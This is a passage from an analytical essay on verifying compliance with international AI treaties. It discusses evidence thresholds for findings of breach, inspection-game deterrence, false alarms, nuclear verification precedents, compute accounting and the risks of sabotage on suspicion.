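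In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in eight proposals for international agreements, but they ended their analysis at detection. They didn't specify how states should respond to a violation, and they left what should trigger a response to future research. Anyone drafting a ladder of responses now therefore has few examples to work from.

### Penalties that grow with certainty

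The last option on the ladder, a partial penalty, is the most controversial because it punishes a party whose guilt is still in doubt. Courts used to do this openly. *Conviction Without Conviction* (Fisher, 2012) describes how medieval European law usually required two witnesses for "full proof" of a serious crime. One witness could amount to "half proof", which justified a lighter punishment.

Fisher proposes a modern version with several classes of conviction. A court might impose a fine if it thought guilt more likely than not, a prison sentence if the evidence was clear and convincing, and a longer sentence if guilt was proved beyond a reasonable doubt. She argues that American courts already do something similar through plea bargains, because a defendant facing weak evidence can usually negotiate a lighter sentence. Teichman (2018) finds the same pattern in legislation, where offences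 designed to be easier to prove carry reduced punishments.

Having lighter penalties available may improve deterrence. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that when courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a heavier penalty makes conviction less likely. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offence may therefore encourage crime. Suppose a tribunal convicts half of all violators when the fine is 100, but only a tenth when the fine is 400. The expected fine falls from 50 to 40. An AI treaty whose only sanction was a total embargo on chips could have the same problem. However, Andreoni concluded that fines should rise with the severity of the offence, which is different from making them rise with the certainty of guilt.

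Scaling a penalty to certainty can increase the average error. Fisher discusses an argument of this kind that David Kaye made in 1982 about civil damages. Suppose a tribunal is 60% sure of a breach and the full fine is 100. If it imposes the full fine, there is a 40% chance that it overcharges an innocent party by 100, so the average error is 40. If it imposes a fine of 60, there is a 40% chance that it overcharges an innocent party by 60 and a 60% chance that it undercharges a guilty one by 40. The average error is then 24 + 24, or 48.

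The smaller fine is better only if large errors are disproportionately harmful. If an error twice as large does four times as much harm, the fine of 60 does 40% less expected harm than the fine of 100. Disproportionate harm is plausible for sanctions on AI developers, because most companies can survive a modest fine but not the loss of all their chips. Fisher similarly points out that a wrongful conviction does less damage when the punishment is lighter.

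Penalties based on a monitor's flag alone would still be a mistake. Suppose the body charges every flagged operator 27% of a full penalty of 100. The 49 innocent operators would pay 73% of the total, and the penalty would barely deter the guilty ones. An operator who hides a run has a 90% chance of being flagged, so it expects to pay about 24, while one who complies expects to pay about 1, so complying saves only 23. If the body instead inspects every flagged site and imposes the full penalty only where inspectors report a run, complying saves about 85. An operator who stood to gain 50 from a hidden run would go ahead under the first policy but not under the second.

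Penalties on innocent operators make compliance less attractive. As Rizzolli and Stanca note in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012), economic theory predicts that convicting an innocent person harms deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. Fisher's best reply is that strong evidence is often unobtainable, and a small penalty may then deter more offenders than none. That is a reason to consider partial penalties where inspection is impossible, but a poor reason to use them instead of inspecting.

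In *Improving Criminal Trials by Reflecting Residual Doubt*, the economists Siegel and Strulovici (2016) propose a version that avoids punishing anyone new. They keep the standard for conviction but give a lighter sentence to convicted people whose guilt is less certain and a heavier one to the rest. They prove that this can improve on a single sentence without convicting more innocent people or making crime more attractive, as long as the single sentence was lighter than society would want for someone certainly guilty. A treaty body could likewise keep its threshold at 67% and impose a modest fine when it was 70% sure and full sanctions when it was 99% sure.

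This suits the fourth position better than Fisher's lower classes of conviction do. But Siegel and Strulovici (2021), in *Judicial Mechanism Design*, also suggest varying the standard for conviction from one crime to another, so their work doesn't defend a fixed threshold.

### Milder steps can do harm too

If the body publishes its estimate that an operator is 27% likely to be hiding a forbidden run, customers and investors may treat the operator as guilty. Scottish courts long had two kinds of acquittal, "not guilty" and "not proven". Siegel and Strulovici explain that neither led to prison, but "not proven" indicated that the defendant was more likely to be guilty. They also say that the stigma of a trial probably depends on how likely people think it is that the defendant is guilty. A published probability could stigmatize an operator in the same way, and it would indicate the likelihood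 of guilt more exactly than "not proven" did.

The body can keep the figure confidential, since Jeffrey's argument requires only that the people who have to act know it. But if the body inspects only flagged sites, anyone who hears about an inspection can infer the 27% chance of a breach. If it also inspects 600 unflagged sites chosen at random, they can infer only about a 3% chance. The extra inspections cost about 600 units, which is a lot to protect 49 reputations unless random inspections have other benefits, such as finding runs that the monitor missed.

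Confidential figures can leak, especially when the governments receiving them are rivals of the accused. But if an inspection finds no breach, the body can at least lower its estimate to 1.8% without having to retract an accusation.

Pauses are harder to keep secret, and a long one can hurt as much as a sanction. A small company that can't use its computers for ten weeks might go bankrupt, even if nobody declares it guilty. If such a pause does 200 units of harm to an innocent operator, the threshold for ordering it is 77%, higher than the threshold for a public finding. A one-week pause might do only 20 units of harm. The body should therefore have its inspectors ready before it orders a pause, limit the pause to the suspicious cluster, and end it automatically unless the inspectors find something.

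The treaty could also compensate operators whom the inspectors clear. Compensation doesn't lower the threshold in the formula, because the treaty's members bear the cost instead of the operator. But it is fairer, and governments that must pay for mistaken pauses will be less likely to order them casually.

### When there is no time for a ladder

The body can take every step whose threshold the evidence meets, so at 27% it could order the emergency pause and send the inspectors on the same day. If it worked through the five steps in order, spending two weeks on each, it would take six weeks to reach the pause, and a forbidden run with a month left would be over by then.

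Baker and colleagues observe that making verification a few hours faster may be of little use if political deliberations take days. One solution is to settle the response in advance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree on warning signs, such as an unusual increase in computing or rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself. When the signs appeared, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before they reached a dangerous capability. Since the signs would show only that danger was approaching, a pause wouldn't imply that anyone had broken the agreement.

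The hardest case is an operator that turns the inspectors away and ignores the order to pause. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define refusing to co-operate as a violation in its own right. The body can usually be certain that the operator refused, so it can find a violation on that basis and impose sanctions without claiming to know what was inside the building.

The refusal is also evidence of a hidden run. If the treaty has a trusted procedure for protecting secrets, the refusal raises the probability of a hidden run to about 77%, as calculated earlier. That is above the 67% threshold, so the body could declare that the operator had hidden a run. Without the procedure, the probability is only about 36%, and the body could make a finding only about the refusal.

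If sanctions for the refusal don't stop the run either, governments may consider cutting off the site's electricity or using force. They could still leave the threshold for a finding unchanged by setting a separate threshold for these measures and admitting that they were acting on a 36% chance of a breach. That would be more honest than declaring a breach they didn't believe had been proved, but it would be very hard to defend afterwards if the site turned out to be running something innocent, such as a weather model.

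## Whether a lower threshold deters more breaches

In most of the calculations so far, a fixed two in every 100 sites were hiding a run, and the threshold affected only how many of them the body declared. But operators and governments will know the threshold. If they expect a finding on weaker evidence, some may decide that a hidden run isn't worth the risk, and a lower threshold would then prevent breaches as well as punish them. However, a lower threshold also changes what happens to parties that comply.

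### The inspection game

Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early years of nuclear arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests. The other side can count the inspections and choose when to violate the agreement.

Von Stengel (2014) gives a general solution in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The state gains 1 from an undetected breach and loses 1 from a detected one, and an inspection always detects a breach in the same period. If the inspector always chose the same period, the state would breach in the other, so the inspector has to randomise. The best plan is to inspect in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. The state's best reply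 is to breach in the first period with probability 1/3. If it hasn't done so, it breaches in the second period whenever the inspection has already been used. Overall, it breaches five times in nine and is caught in one of those five.

In 1966 Michael Maschler added what later writers call inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces the odds of inspecting in advance and must keep to them. If the announced chance of an early inspection is just above 1/3, the state does better to wait than to breach in the first period. It then breaches only if the inspector has already used up the inspection, so the commitment reduces the chance of a breach from 56% to about 33% without any extra inspections.

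Inspectors in these games never accuse anyone wrongly. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends the problem of testing a statistical hypothesis, so it allows for both false accusations and missed breaches. The inspector picks a test, and a state that knows the test then chooses whether to breach. Lowering the threshold for a finding may therefore change how many states cheat, whereas lowering the threshold for diagnosing a disease doesn't change how many people have it.

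### The deterrence margin

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, works out when a state will comply if the test can produce false alarms. Five quantities matter:

- D is the detection probability.
- A is the false-alarm rate.
- b is the penalty for a breach that the inspector detects.
- d is the gain from a breach that the inspector misses.
- e is the harm that a false accusation does to the state.

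A state that complies expects to lose Ae. A state that breaches loses b with probability D and gains d with probability 1 − D, so it expects d(1 − D) − bD. The advantage of complying is the difference between the two, which we can call the deterrence margin:

−Ae − [d(1 − D) − bD] = D(b + d) − d − Ae

The state complies if the margin is positive. Suppose b is 10, d is 5 and e is 10, and the body turns every alarm into a finding. It can use a strict threshold or a lax one:

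| Threshold | Detection probability | False-alarm rate | Deterrence margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 70% | 5% | 10.5 − 5 − 0.5 = 5.0 |
| Lax | 90% | 40% | 13.5 − 5 − 4 = 4.5 |

The lax threshold deters slightly less even though it catches far more breaches. Better detection adds 3 to the margin, but the extra false alarms subtract 3.5. False alarms, like penalties on innocent operators, reduce the benefit of complying.

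Lowering the threshold adds 20 percentage points of detection and 35 points of false alarms, so the newly admitted evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20/35, or 0.57. This means a compliant state is more likely to produce that evidence than a cheating one. A lower threshold strengthens deterrence only if this ratio is above e/(b + d), which is 0.67 here, so the change would not strengthen deterrence. The base rate doesn't affect this condition, because a state deciding whether to cheat compares its own gains and losses. For the same reason, the harm a breach would do to the rest of the world affects which threshold deters best only if it changes b, d or e.

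It may well change d, since a system powerful enough to be catastrophic could also be a great prize. A larger gain favours the lax threshold:

| Gain from an undetected breach (d) | Margin with strict threshold | Margin with lax threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 7.5 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 30 | −2.5 | 2.0 |

When the gain is 30, only the lax threshold deters. This is the strongest argument for lowering the threshold as the stakes rise, but it assumes that a finding takes the gain away. If the state has already trained the system and copied it somewhere safe, it keeps the gain, d, whatever the inspector declares. The margin is then Db − d − Ae. With d at 5, the margin is 1.5 for the strict threshold and zero for the lax one. This difference stays the same however large d is. So a lower threshold is better at deterring the most tempting breaches only if the finding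 comes early enough to take the gain away.

The result also depends on e, the state's loss from a false alarm. Avenhaus assumes that this loss is smaller than the penalty for a real breach, which is reasonable if the inspector soon clears up the alarm. With e at 2, the margins are 5.4 for the strict threshold and 7.7 for the lax one, so the lax threshold now deters better. The two deter equally well when e is about 8.6. The body and the state can tolerate many alarms if an alarm only brings a visit from inspectors, as on the lower steps of a response ladder, but not if each one becomes a public finding.

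### An inspector who stops looking

Avenhaus points out that false alarms can also weaken a treaty by discouraging inspection. If a state always complied, every alarm would be false, and an inspector who disliked false alarms would do better not to verify at all. The state could then cheat without being caught. In equilibrium, the state breaches just often enough to make verification worthwhile for the inspector.

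Suppose the inspector is 1 unit worse off after a false alarm, and 10 units better off detecting a breach than missing one. The state then breaches about 0.7% of the time under the strict threshold, but about 4.3% under the lax one, because the inspector needs more real breaches to make up for the false alarms.

Avenhaus's remedy is again inspector leadership, in which the inspector always verifies and credibly announces a false-alarm rate in advance. The best rate for the inspector is the lowest one at which the state does better by complying. A higher rate would produce more false accusations without preventing any more violations, because the state would already be complying.

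The same problem affects a treaty body that relies on posterior probabilities. At the flagged data centre, a base rate of 2% gave a 27% chance of a breach. If the treaty worked so well that only 0.2% of sites were hiding runs, the same flag would imply a chance of about 3.5%. A body with a threshold of 9% would stop making findings, and operators who noticed could start cheating again. To keep deterring them, the body would have to commit to acting on a fixed strength of evidence, even when hardly anybody cheats. But most of the operators it accused would then be innocent, which is a strong reason to require better evidence than a single flag.

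### How nuclear inspectors set their error rates

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from power stations and other civilian plants to weapons. Its starting point is the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235.

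The deadline for detection depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The agency's traditional goals are a month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, it has usually aimed for a detection probability of about 90% and a false-alarm rate of at most about 5%.

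The agency therefore checks more dangerous material more often and counts a smaller loss of it as significant, but it doesn't accept a false-alarm rate of 40%. An AI agreement could likewise specify how large a run monitors must be able to detect, and how soon, before anyone argues about the threshold for a finding.

The method works less well at large plants. Inspectors compare the nuclear material that should be in a plant with the material they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, because no measurement is exact and material sticks to pipes. The IAEA tests whether the difference is larger than measurement error can explain.

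Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 1%, or 80 kilograms. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms, a tenth of that. If the errors follow a bell curve and the false-alarm rate is 5%, an annual balance would detect the loss of 8 kilograms about 6% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. To detect it 90% of the time, inspectors would have to lower the threshold until 88% of honest plants failed. If they kept the false-alarm rate at 5%, the smallest loss they could detect 90% of the time would be about 234 kilograms, or 29 significant quantities.

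No threshold makes this a good test. Inspectors need better measurements, smaller balances or other kinds of evidence, such as the seals and cameras the IAEA uses alongside its accounts. At some large plants the IAEA also uses near-real-time accounting, in which the operator shares detailed records almost as soon as it makes them. Inspectors can then draw up a balance much more often than once a year. Each balance covers less material, so its error in kilograms is smaller, but inspectors run more tests, and each one can give a wrong result.

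### Many tests, many alarms

An inspectorate that tests each of 100 sites every month runs 1,200 tests a year. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it can expect 60 false alarms a year even if every site is compliant. If the errors are independent, each compliant site has a 46% chance of at least one during the year.

The inspectorate could instead choose a threshold that gives each site a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year, which would require a monthly false-alarm rate of about 0.43%. For a bell-curve test that detects 90% of breaches at the original threshold, the monthly detection probability would fall to about 62%. But a breach that lasts three months would be tested three times, and the probability that at least one test detects it is about 94%.

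*Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) compares such tests by their average run length, which is the average time before a test raises an alarm. This measure is sufficient when testing continues indefinitely and the players care less about the distant future. The paper calculates one run length for legal behaviour and one for illegal behaviour. In the monthly example, the stricter threshold lengthens the average wait for a false alarm from 20 months to more than 19 years, while the average wait before the inspectorate detects a continuing breach rises only from 1.1 months to 1.6. The stricter threshold is therefore much better unless the breach does its damage within weeks.

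False alarms can raise the penalty needed to deter a breach, though some specialists think they hardly matter in nuclear inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, modelled a plant that receives two surprise inspections a year, followed by a thorough one that always detects a breach. The operator gains more the longer a breach goes undetected. If each surprise inspection has a 50% chance of detecting a breach and there are no false alarms, the operator complies when the penalty is at least 50% of the gain from a breach that lasts all year. If the operator loses an average of 10% of that gain per inspection to false alarms, the required penalty under their formula rises to about 63% of it.

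They nevertheless conclude that planners may ignore false alarms, because they expect such alarms to do very little harm. In their model, the inspector clears up each alarm and the game continues. The IAEA also warns that an anomaly from a seal or camera doesn't necessarily mean that anybody has removed material, and inspectors settle the question by measuring the material. The advice to ignore false alarms is sensible when inspectors can clear them up this way, but it doesn't apply to a treaty body that makes a public finding every time an alarm goes off.

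### When the instrument is biased

More tests for a breach don't help if they all have the same fault. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration repeatedly charged that some Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit. It based this charge on the strength of the seismic waves that reached stations abroad.

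American analysts had learned to estimate an explosion's size from the strength of its seismic waves largely through tests in Nevada. The rock deep beneath Nevada is hotter than the rock beneath the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, and it weakens the waves more. A Soviet test therefore produced a stronger signal than a Nevada test of the same size, and it looked bigger than it was unless analysts fully corrected for the difference. Many seismologists argued that the official correction was too small. The United States reduced its estimates in 1986, and in 1988 the two countries measured explosions at each other's test sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports no clear violation of any nuclear test-ban treaty.

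Suppose the conversion makes every Soviet test look 50% bigger, so that a legal test of 120 kilotons looks like 180. Random errors cancel out over many tests, but this one doesn't. After 20 tests, an analyst who treated the readings as independent evidence could easily report a posterior probability of a breach above 99%, even if every test was legal. Raising the threshold for a finding to 95% would not have protected the Soviet Union from this mistake, and lowering it would have produced false findings sooner.

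A biased test is also a poor deterrent. If an instrument flags 95% of violators but also 90% of states that comply, the margin with the original payoffs is 14.25 − 5 − 9, or 0.25, so a state gains almost nothing by obeying the treaty. Calibration corrected the bias in this case, which required each country to let the other's scientists onto its test site.

### Lawful work that nobody does

In the inspection game, a state either complies or breaches, but there are several ways to comply. An operator could run a large climate simulation that might look like a forbidden training run, or it could leave its chips idle to avoid the risk of being wrongly found in breach. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, studies what happens when a threshold discourages harmless as well as harmful activity.

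In the main model, some people have the chance to commit a harmful act and others a harmless one that looks similar. Each person knows which kind of act theirs is and how much they would gain from it, but the authorities know neither. The authorities choose how many acts to examine, how large the penalty is, and how strong the evidence must be. People act if their gain is larger than the expected penalty, which for a harmless act comes from the risk of a mistaken finding. A lower threshold deters more harmful acts, but it also deters some useful ones, an effect Kaplow calls chilling.

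The best threshold balances deterring harmful acts against discouraging useful ones. It is lower when a breach would do more harm, because deterring the breach is then worth losing more useful activity, and higher when there is more harmless activity that the authorities could mistake for a breach. Other things being equal, this supports a lower threshold for the most dangerous red lines. But other things may not be equal for AI, because the largest lawful computing projects are probably among the most valuable and also the easiest to mistake for forbidden runs.

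Kaplow also shows that a higher threshold can increase the number of mistaken penalties. Suppose 100 operators are considering lawful projects that might look like breaches:

| Threshold | Operators who go ahead | Chance of a false finding for each | False findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| High | 60 | 10% | 6 |

Each operator is much less likely to be wrongly found in breach under the high threshold, but so many more of them go ahead that the number of false findings doubles. In Kaplow's model, this happens whenever the fall in risk causes a proportionally larger rise in harmless activity. A treaty body therefore shouldn't treat having made only three false findings as a success, because it may have deterred 90 operators from doing anything useful.

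A simpler model in the same paper leaves out the harmless projects, so people can only commit the harmful act or do nothing, and both choices carry some risk of a penalty. The threshold that deters best then has the largest gap between the detection probability and the false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, that is the strict threshold, with a gap of 65 percentage points against 50 for the lax one. As in the inspection game, the harmfulness of the act doesn't affect which threshold deters best. Greater harm lowers the socially best threshold in Kaplow's main model because it makes chilling more acceptable, which is a judgement about what society should give up.

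### Looking harder

Kaplow compares a lower threshold with more enforcement. If the authorities examine more cases, they bring in strong and weak cases in the same proportions as before. If they lower the threshold, they add only cases with weaker evidence than any they acted on before. For the same amount of deterrence, the lower threshold therefore chills more lawful activity, but it requires no extra spending on inspectors or equipment.

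If the inspectorate can examine only half the sites, the strict threshold from the earlier example gives an operator an overall detection probability of 35% and a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, so the margin is zero. Examining every site raises the margin to 5.0. Switching to the lax threshold while still examining only half the sites gives a margin of −0.25, so the operator would do slightly better by cheating.

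Nuclear history fits this fairly well. Baker (2023) writes that the early IAEA system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded by greatly strengthening the system, and newer agreements let inspectors investigate suspect sites much more readily. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest system in wide use. Lowering the threshold for declaring a breach based on the accounts from Iraq's declared sites would have done little to reveal the secret ones.

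Some cases favour a lower threshold. In Kaplow's second model, investigations begin only after somebody has observed a harmful act, such as a murder or the pollution of groundwater. Most people doing harmless things then never attract attention, so a low threshold discourages fewer of them. Deterrence also saves money, because each breach prevented is one fewer to investigate. This model fits a body looking for the developer of a dangerous AI system that is already spreading between computers, but not a body that routinely scans data centres for hidden runs.

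### Accounting for computation

Monitors of AI chips may face a version of the plutonium problem. Baker and colleagues describe an approach called compute accounting, in which a data centre declares what its chips have been doing and a verifier checks the declaration by repeating part of the work on trusted computers. Sensors such as power meters provide an estimate of the chips' total computation. If the declared work falls well short of that estimate, the chips may also have been doing undeclared work.

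An honest operator can also have a gap. Its software may be inefficient, so a declared job takes more chip time than the verifier's model predicts. Some operations may run twice, and repeating a calculation on different hardware may not give exactly the same answer. Baker and colleagues list predicting a cluster's efficiency and power use on a given job as an open research problem. They think security features built into the chips could eventually leave smaller margins of error than external sensors.

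Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the accounts have a typical error of 3%, or 3,000 chips' worth of work. Baker and colleagues count thousands of chips running for several months as large-scale use, so an error of this size matters. If the errors follow a bell curve and the verifier allows a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would detect the misuse of 3,000 chips only about 26% of the time. To detect it 90% of the time, the verifier would have to accept a false-alarm rate of about 61%. The error might also be a bias, as it was with the Soviet tests. If the verifier's model were based on one country's most efficient laboratories, every honest operator in a country with older software could seem to be hiding something.

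Combining methods helps much more than lowering the threshold for one. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, ranging from chip features to whistleblowers. Suppose two layers each operate at the lax threshold, with a 90% detection rate and a 40% false-alarm rate, and the body makes a finding only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the combined detection rate is 81% and the combined false-alarm rate is 16%. With the original payoffs, the margin is 5.55, which is better than either the strict or the lax threshold alone.

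A low threshold is more promising when it applies to individual layers and no single layer can trigger a finding. The benefit shrinks if the same innocent event sets off more than one layer, so engineers have to test the layers together, including on unusual but lawful work. When Baker and colleagues published their paper in 2025, many of the technologies they described had yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

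### Three inspections or seven

Even with well-tested error rates, governments would still have to decide which errors to accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, illustrates this with the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not scientific findings. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

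Dresher's game suggests why the science couldn't settle the number. Suppose there are 20 suspicious tremors a year, a violator plans one secret test that would gain it 1 unit, and each inspection is infallible. Using von Stengel's formula, the violator's expected gain is:

| Penalty if inspectors catch the test | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.0007 |

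Under a nuclear test ban, seven inspections deter cheating better than three if the penalty is the same, but three can deter better if the penalty is heavier. Before choosing a number, a government needs to judge how much the other side wants to test and what would happen to it if it were caught, neither of which seismographs can measure.

Daley accepts that technical evidence limits the reasonable choices, since instruments have detection limits and measurable false-alarm rates. But politicians who dislike an agreement can treat any remaining possibility of cheating as proof that nobody can verify it. Daley expects the same fight over limits on AI training. Fear of spying will lead states to restrict access, which will leave more uncertainty. Domestic opponents will use that uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which will require more access.

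AMC Insights (2026) scored existing treaties on how intensive their verification is and found signs that politics had shaped it. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, scored 56.84, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. For the treaties that didn't fit the general pattern, including the Biological Weapons Convention, the politics of the negotiations explained the score better than the danger of the weapons did.

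Evidence can still inform a political choice. Daley recommends that the parties test monitoring systems together before their positions harden, using threats agreed in advance, independent replication and published ranges of uncertainty. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI moves too fast for that, so Daley proposes short testing cycles that the parties can revise as they go.

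## Whether false findings cost more when the stakes are higher

The expected-cost argument lowers the threshold for dangerous behaviour only if missed breaches become more harmful while false findings don't. At the flagged data centre, a missed breach did up to 1,000 units of harm (M) and a false finding did 1 (F), so a 27% chance of a breach was far above the threshold. If the data centre instead belonged to a nuclear-armed state, and falsely accusing that state would do 500 units of harm, the threshold would be 500/(500 + 1,000), or 33%, and a 27% chance would not justify a finding.

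| Missed breach (M) | False finding (F) | M/F | Threshold | Is 27% enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 9% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 9% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 33% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 2 | 33% | No |

The last two rows have the same threshold because only the ratio matters.

At 27%, the body should hold back only if F is more than about 37% of M. If M is a catastrophe, embarrassment and lost customers fall far below that level, so holding back is justified only if a false finding carries a serious risk of causing a catastrophe itself.

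### How a false finding does its damage

Retaliation, through sanctions, cyberattacks or worse, is the most direct way that higher stakes could make a false finding more harmful. But guilty states may retaliate too, which reduces the harm a correct finding prevents overall. Suppose that, before any retaliation, a finding does 1 unit of harm if it is false and prevents 1,000 if it is true, and that retaliation does 300 units of harm. If only innocent states retaliate, F is 301 and M is still 1,000, so the threshold is 23%. If guilty states retaliate too, M falls to 700 and the threshold rises to 30%. The flagged site would therefore meet the threshold only if guilty states don't retaliate.

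*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that miscalculation could be especially likely in a crisis, when policymakers have little time and large amounts of AI-generated data to assess. But it also gives reasons to doubt that states would go as far as a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, strikes might not eliminate a rival's programme, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. These doubts reduce F, because a false finding is less likely to lead to war. They also reduce M, because a finding prevents little harm if nobody dares to act on it.

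A false finding can also destroy the agreement and restart the race the agreement had stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two governments that each choose between pausing an AI programme and advancing it. Each government's first choice is to advance while the other pauses, followed by a joint pause (worth C), an open race (R), and pausing while the other advances (S). The paper uses these payoffs to study verification, and notes that the gain from cooperation, C − R, limits what a government will give up for verification.

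The same payoffs give a threshold for an accuser that considers only its own interests. Suppose a finding ends the pause and both sides race. If the finding is false, the accuser gets R when it could have had C, so F is C − R. If it is true, the accuser gets R when it would otherwise have had S, so M is R − S. The threshold is (C − R)/(C − S). With C at 100 and S at 0, it depends entirely on how bad the race would be:

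| Value of an open race (R) | F | M | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The threshold for a finding depends on the relative sizes of the payoffs, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it. Two governments can therefore agree that the stakes are enormous and still want very different thresholds. One that mainly fears falling behind will accept weak evidence, while one that expects the race to end in disaster will want to be nearly certain before restarting it. If a finding only closes one site and the pause continues elsewhere, F, the harm from a false finding, is much smaller and this calculation doesn't apply.

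### Cooperating when the evidence is noisy

An agreement has to survive many rounds of monitoring, so the damage from a false alarm depends on how long the parties stop cooperating afterwards. If one false alarm ends cooperation for good, an agreement with a false-alarm rate of 5% per round lasts about 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. At 1%, it lasts about 100. With monthly monitoring, these averages are about 20 months and a little over eight years.

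The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a similar problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms in a cartel agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, so when the price drops, it can't tell whether somebody has cheated or demand has fallen. In Green and Porter's model, a price below a set trigger starts a price war that lasts for a fixed time, after which the firms co-operate again. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so every price war is caused by weak demand. The firms know this, but they start price wars anyway because cheating would be profitable if low prices went unpunished.

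This result is an uncomfortable one for an AI agreement, because a treaty that works perfectly may still have to punish people for bad luck, though the result also shows that the punishment can end.

Research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, reaches a similar conclusion. A player who copies the other's last move does well when both see each other's moves accurately. But if one of two such players cheats by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and the cycle can last a long time. Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod examined remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). One is generosity, which means leaving some of the other player's cheating unpunished. Another is contrition, which means not retaliating when the other player is punishing one's own mistake.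 A contrite accuser whose finding turned out to be false would accept a limited countermeasure from the accused without retaliating.

The more a player can gain by cheating, the less often the other player can forgive it without making cheating worthwhile. In the standard version of the game, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation, a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5, and the cheated player gets 0. Cheating once gains 2 points now and loses 3 next round if the other player punishes it, so cheating is worthwhile if the other player forgives it more than a third of the time. If the reward for cheating rises from 5 points to 5.5, that limit falls to a sixth.

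The length of a suspension works the same way. Suppose a round of cooperation is worth 1 unit more to each state than a round of racing, a secret breach sets off an alarm 90% of the time, and every alarm suspends the agreement for a fixed number of rounds. If the states care about later rounds as much as the present one, the shortest suspension that deters cheating is:

| One-off gain from cheating | Suspension needed at 5% false alarms | Share of rounds spent cooperating | Suspension needed at 1% false alarms | Share of rounds spent cooperating |
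| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 rounds | 87% | 3 rounds | 97% |
| 10 | 29 rounds | 41% | 13 rounds | 88% |
| 20 | None is long enough | – | 29 rounds | 78% |

A stronger temptation to cheat therefore requires a harsher punishment, which makes each false alarm more harmful. This is the best theoretical reason to expect F to rise with the stakes, at least where a powerful forbidden system would also greatly benefit the party that built it. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a permanent suspension cannot deter cheating that gains more than 17 units. Better monitors make the agreement workable in these cases, and a penalty that falls only on the party at fault might do so too.

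### Sabotage on suspicion

A fierce dispute about false alarms in AI concerns a proposal to respond to danger with sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any great power would disable a rival's project to build superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It might start by secretly degrading training runs, then attack data centres if that failed. Because each side would expect this, neither would openly try to gain dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

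Under MAIM, a state can attack once it is suspicious enough, without declaring a breach or persuading anyone else, so the threshold that matters is the one for using force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says such a regime may be the default, and that it would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

It is hard to see enough of a rival's AI work to judge it correctly. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in August 2025, imagines American analysts noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips. They conclude that China is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Washington begins sabotage, and China retaliates. MAIM's designers mainly propose to watch chips, computing power and data centres, but the commentary points out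 that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. An observer who watches only hardware can therefore mistake harmless activity for a threat and can also miss a real advance.

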